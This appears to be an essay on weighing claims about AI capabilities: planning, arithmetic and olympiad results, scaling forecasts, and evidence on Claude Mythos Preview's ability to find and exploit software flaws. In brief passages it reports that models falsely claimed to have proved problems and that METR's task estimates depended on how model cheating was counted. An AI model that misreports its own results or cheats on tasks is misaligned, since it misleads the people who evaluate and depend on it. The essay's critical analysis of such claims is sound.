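C is the logarithm (base 10) of the computing power used in training, H is the share of the solution shown as a hint, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. If b is ten times a, showing another tenth of the solution helps as much as multiplying the computing power by ten. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

Across several model families and three benchmarks, forecasting with hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one family, the two smallest models scored so close to zero on a mathematics test that an ordinary forecast put the largest at nearly 100%. The largest model actually scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three points.

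The method requires a worked solution to every problem, so it cannot forecast success on problems nobody has solved. Only one of the five model families was designed for such comparisons. For that family, using a single training run at most sizes, instead of averaging several, raised the average error from 3.3 points to 10.2. The curve also describes what happens when developers scale up a familiar training method, and it might not hold for a new one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple trends often hold under controlled conditions but frequently fail when models come from different developers with different methods.

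### Claims that models could not plan, calculate or prove

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. When the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions in a block-stacking puzzle but kept the logic the same, no model solved more than 4.3% of the problems. The paper also argued from principle that a system that takes a fixed amount of time for each token cannot be reasoning properly.

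In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on 360 new and much harder planning problems, without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, and 231 when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised familiar puzzles despite the disguised names. But in the four types of problem where it never did so, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

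The 2024 figures may well have been accurate for the models of the time, but it was a mistake to turn them into a general claim about what models cannot do. The argument from principle applies to the calculation behind a single token, and a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning does far more calculation. Kambhampati and colleagues had considered this objection and replied that writing out the reasoning changes the original task. A narrower version of their claim, about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, is still defensible.

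The claim that models can plan also needs qualification. The conventional programs ran on one processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem, and often took only seconds, while the language models used far more computing power. The conventional programs are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

The claim that models are bad at arithmetic still holds, but more narrowly than before. Kreitner and colleagues found that leading models were already excellent at adding numbers of up to 15 digits. Bie and colleagues reported in February 2026 that "all frontier models" add less accurately as numbers get longer, up to 100 digits, but their prompt asked for just the answer, and most of the models had no calculator. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better. The researchers tried other prompts without much success, and argued that an intelligent system should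 not depend on the wording. That is a reasonable standard for intelligence, but an accountant who gives the model a calculator needs to know how accurately it adds with one.

Petrov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". The best of the 11 models tested scored about 30%. That July, the president of the International Mathematical Olympiad confirmed that a Google DeepMind system had earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The system had general hints for such problems in its instructions and access to a collection of good solutions to other problems.

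Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO. Three models graded the answers. Petrov and colleagues had found that model graders could inflate scores up to 22-fold, so the exact score is less certain than the human-graded olympiad result. The claim about "current" models covered only those available at the time, so later progress did not prove it false, and it misled only readers who took it as a lasting limit.

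The same study reported that models almost always claimed to have solved the problems, even when they had not. This has changed too. When MathArena asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements in August 2026, it did not claim a proof in any of its 168 answers.

Some claims of inability are too broad to test on current models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Developers also train current models on the results of the models' own attempts at problems, so a success by one of them wouldn't refute the claim. A failure wouldn't prove it either, because a later system might succeed.

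### Claude Mythos Preview

Claims of new abilities have also looked weaker on closer inspection. An OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but their solutions had already been published. In an older example from Mitchell, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones.

The claims about Claude Mythos Preview held up better. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each skill in June.

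Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several benchmarks were close to saturation. Some tests had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April.

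The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. The new model's practical advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

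The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Incentives and selective reporting

People who make bold claims often benefit from them. Mitchell notes that companies usually announce a new model with benchmarks on which it beats its competitors. If a company compared its model with an equally good competitor on 20 benchmarks, its model would come out ahead on about ten by chance, and the company could publish only those results. Academic researchers have a similar incentive, because a record score can help get a paper into a leading conference.

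Critics can select their evidence too. If a model is right 99% of the time, someone who asks it 500 simple questions will get about five wrong answers, and readers may see only those. Mitchell herself writes that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" real-world ability, but gives no count of how often it does.

Safety researchers may reasonably think it worse to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, which can lead them to emphasise the most worrying results. After critics called his video about Mythos alarmist, the podcast host Rob Wiblin estimated a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Developers can also gain from alarm, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not test the model and it was unclear what part people had played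 (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

If someone has an incentive to make a claim, that is a reason to check the claim, not to reject it. Some researchers publish results that go against their own interests or earlier conclusions. Corrêa and Seipp reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat a planning program they had helped write. Several of the researchers who reported the models' poor proofs in 2025 now run MathArena, where they estimate that the best model has gone from 17.6% to 80.6% since May of that year.

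### Decisions that cannot wait

One objection to this caution is that governments and companies have to act before the evidence is complete. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges governments to treat the Mythos model as a national security risk that requires urgent action.

Acting early does not require certainty, because the decision also depends on the costs. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and would prevent an attack that would cost it $50 million. The precaution is worth paying for if the attack has more than a 2% chance of success. If a model has failed at the attack in 100 realistic tests, its success rate could still be as high as 3%, so the company should not skip the precaution because of those results. The model would have to fail about 150 times in a row to bring that upper limit down to 2%.

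Someone deciding whether to let a model run the accounts unsupervised has the opposite problem. The more serious mistake is to believe the model can do the job when it can't, so a few successes are not enough. In both cases, an honest range is more useful than a confident verdict. Even if Mythos Preview was only three months ahead of the trend, software companies had less time to repair flaws than they expected. They could act on that without settling whether the model was also a sudden advance in finding flaws.

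### Rewriting a bold claim

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that Mythos, working on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That claim may be true, but it leaves out most of what a reader needs to assess it, including the number of attempts, the cost, the defences in place and how an earlier model would have done with the same resources.

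A well-formed claim specifies the model version and date, the range of tasks, and the prompt, tools, number of tries and budget. It includes a success rate or comparison with its uncertainty, who ran the test, and which questions the tests left open. It should also include how the testers scored doubtful cases, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating.

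With the evidence available in June 2026, a better claim about Mythos would be:

On Epoch AI's index of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, often when they are given a description of the flaw and one attempt per task is counted. Organisations found many more flaws after the model's release, but they probably also spent much more on looking for them. These results leave unclear how much better the model is than earlier ones at finding flaws on the same budget, and whether it can break into well-defended systems.

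This version is longer and less exciting, but it shows which experiment to run next. Testers could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same unexamined code, then count the real flaws and false alarms each model reports.
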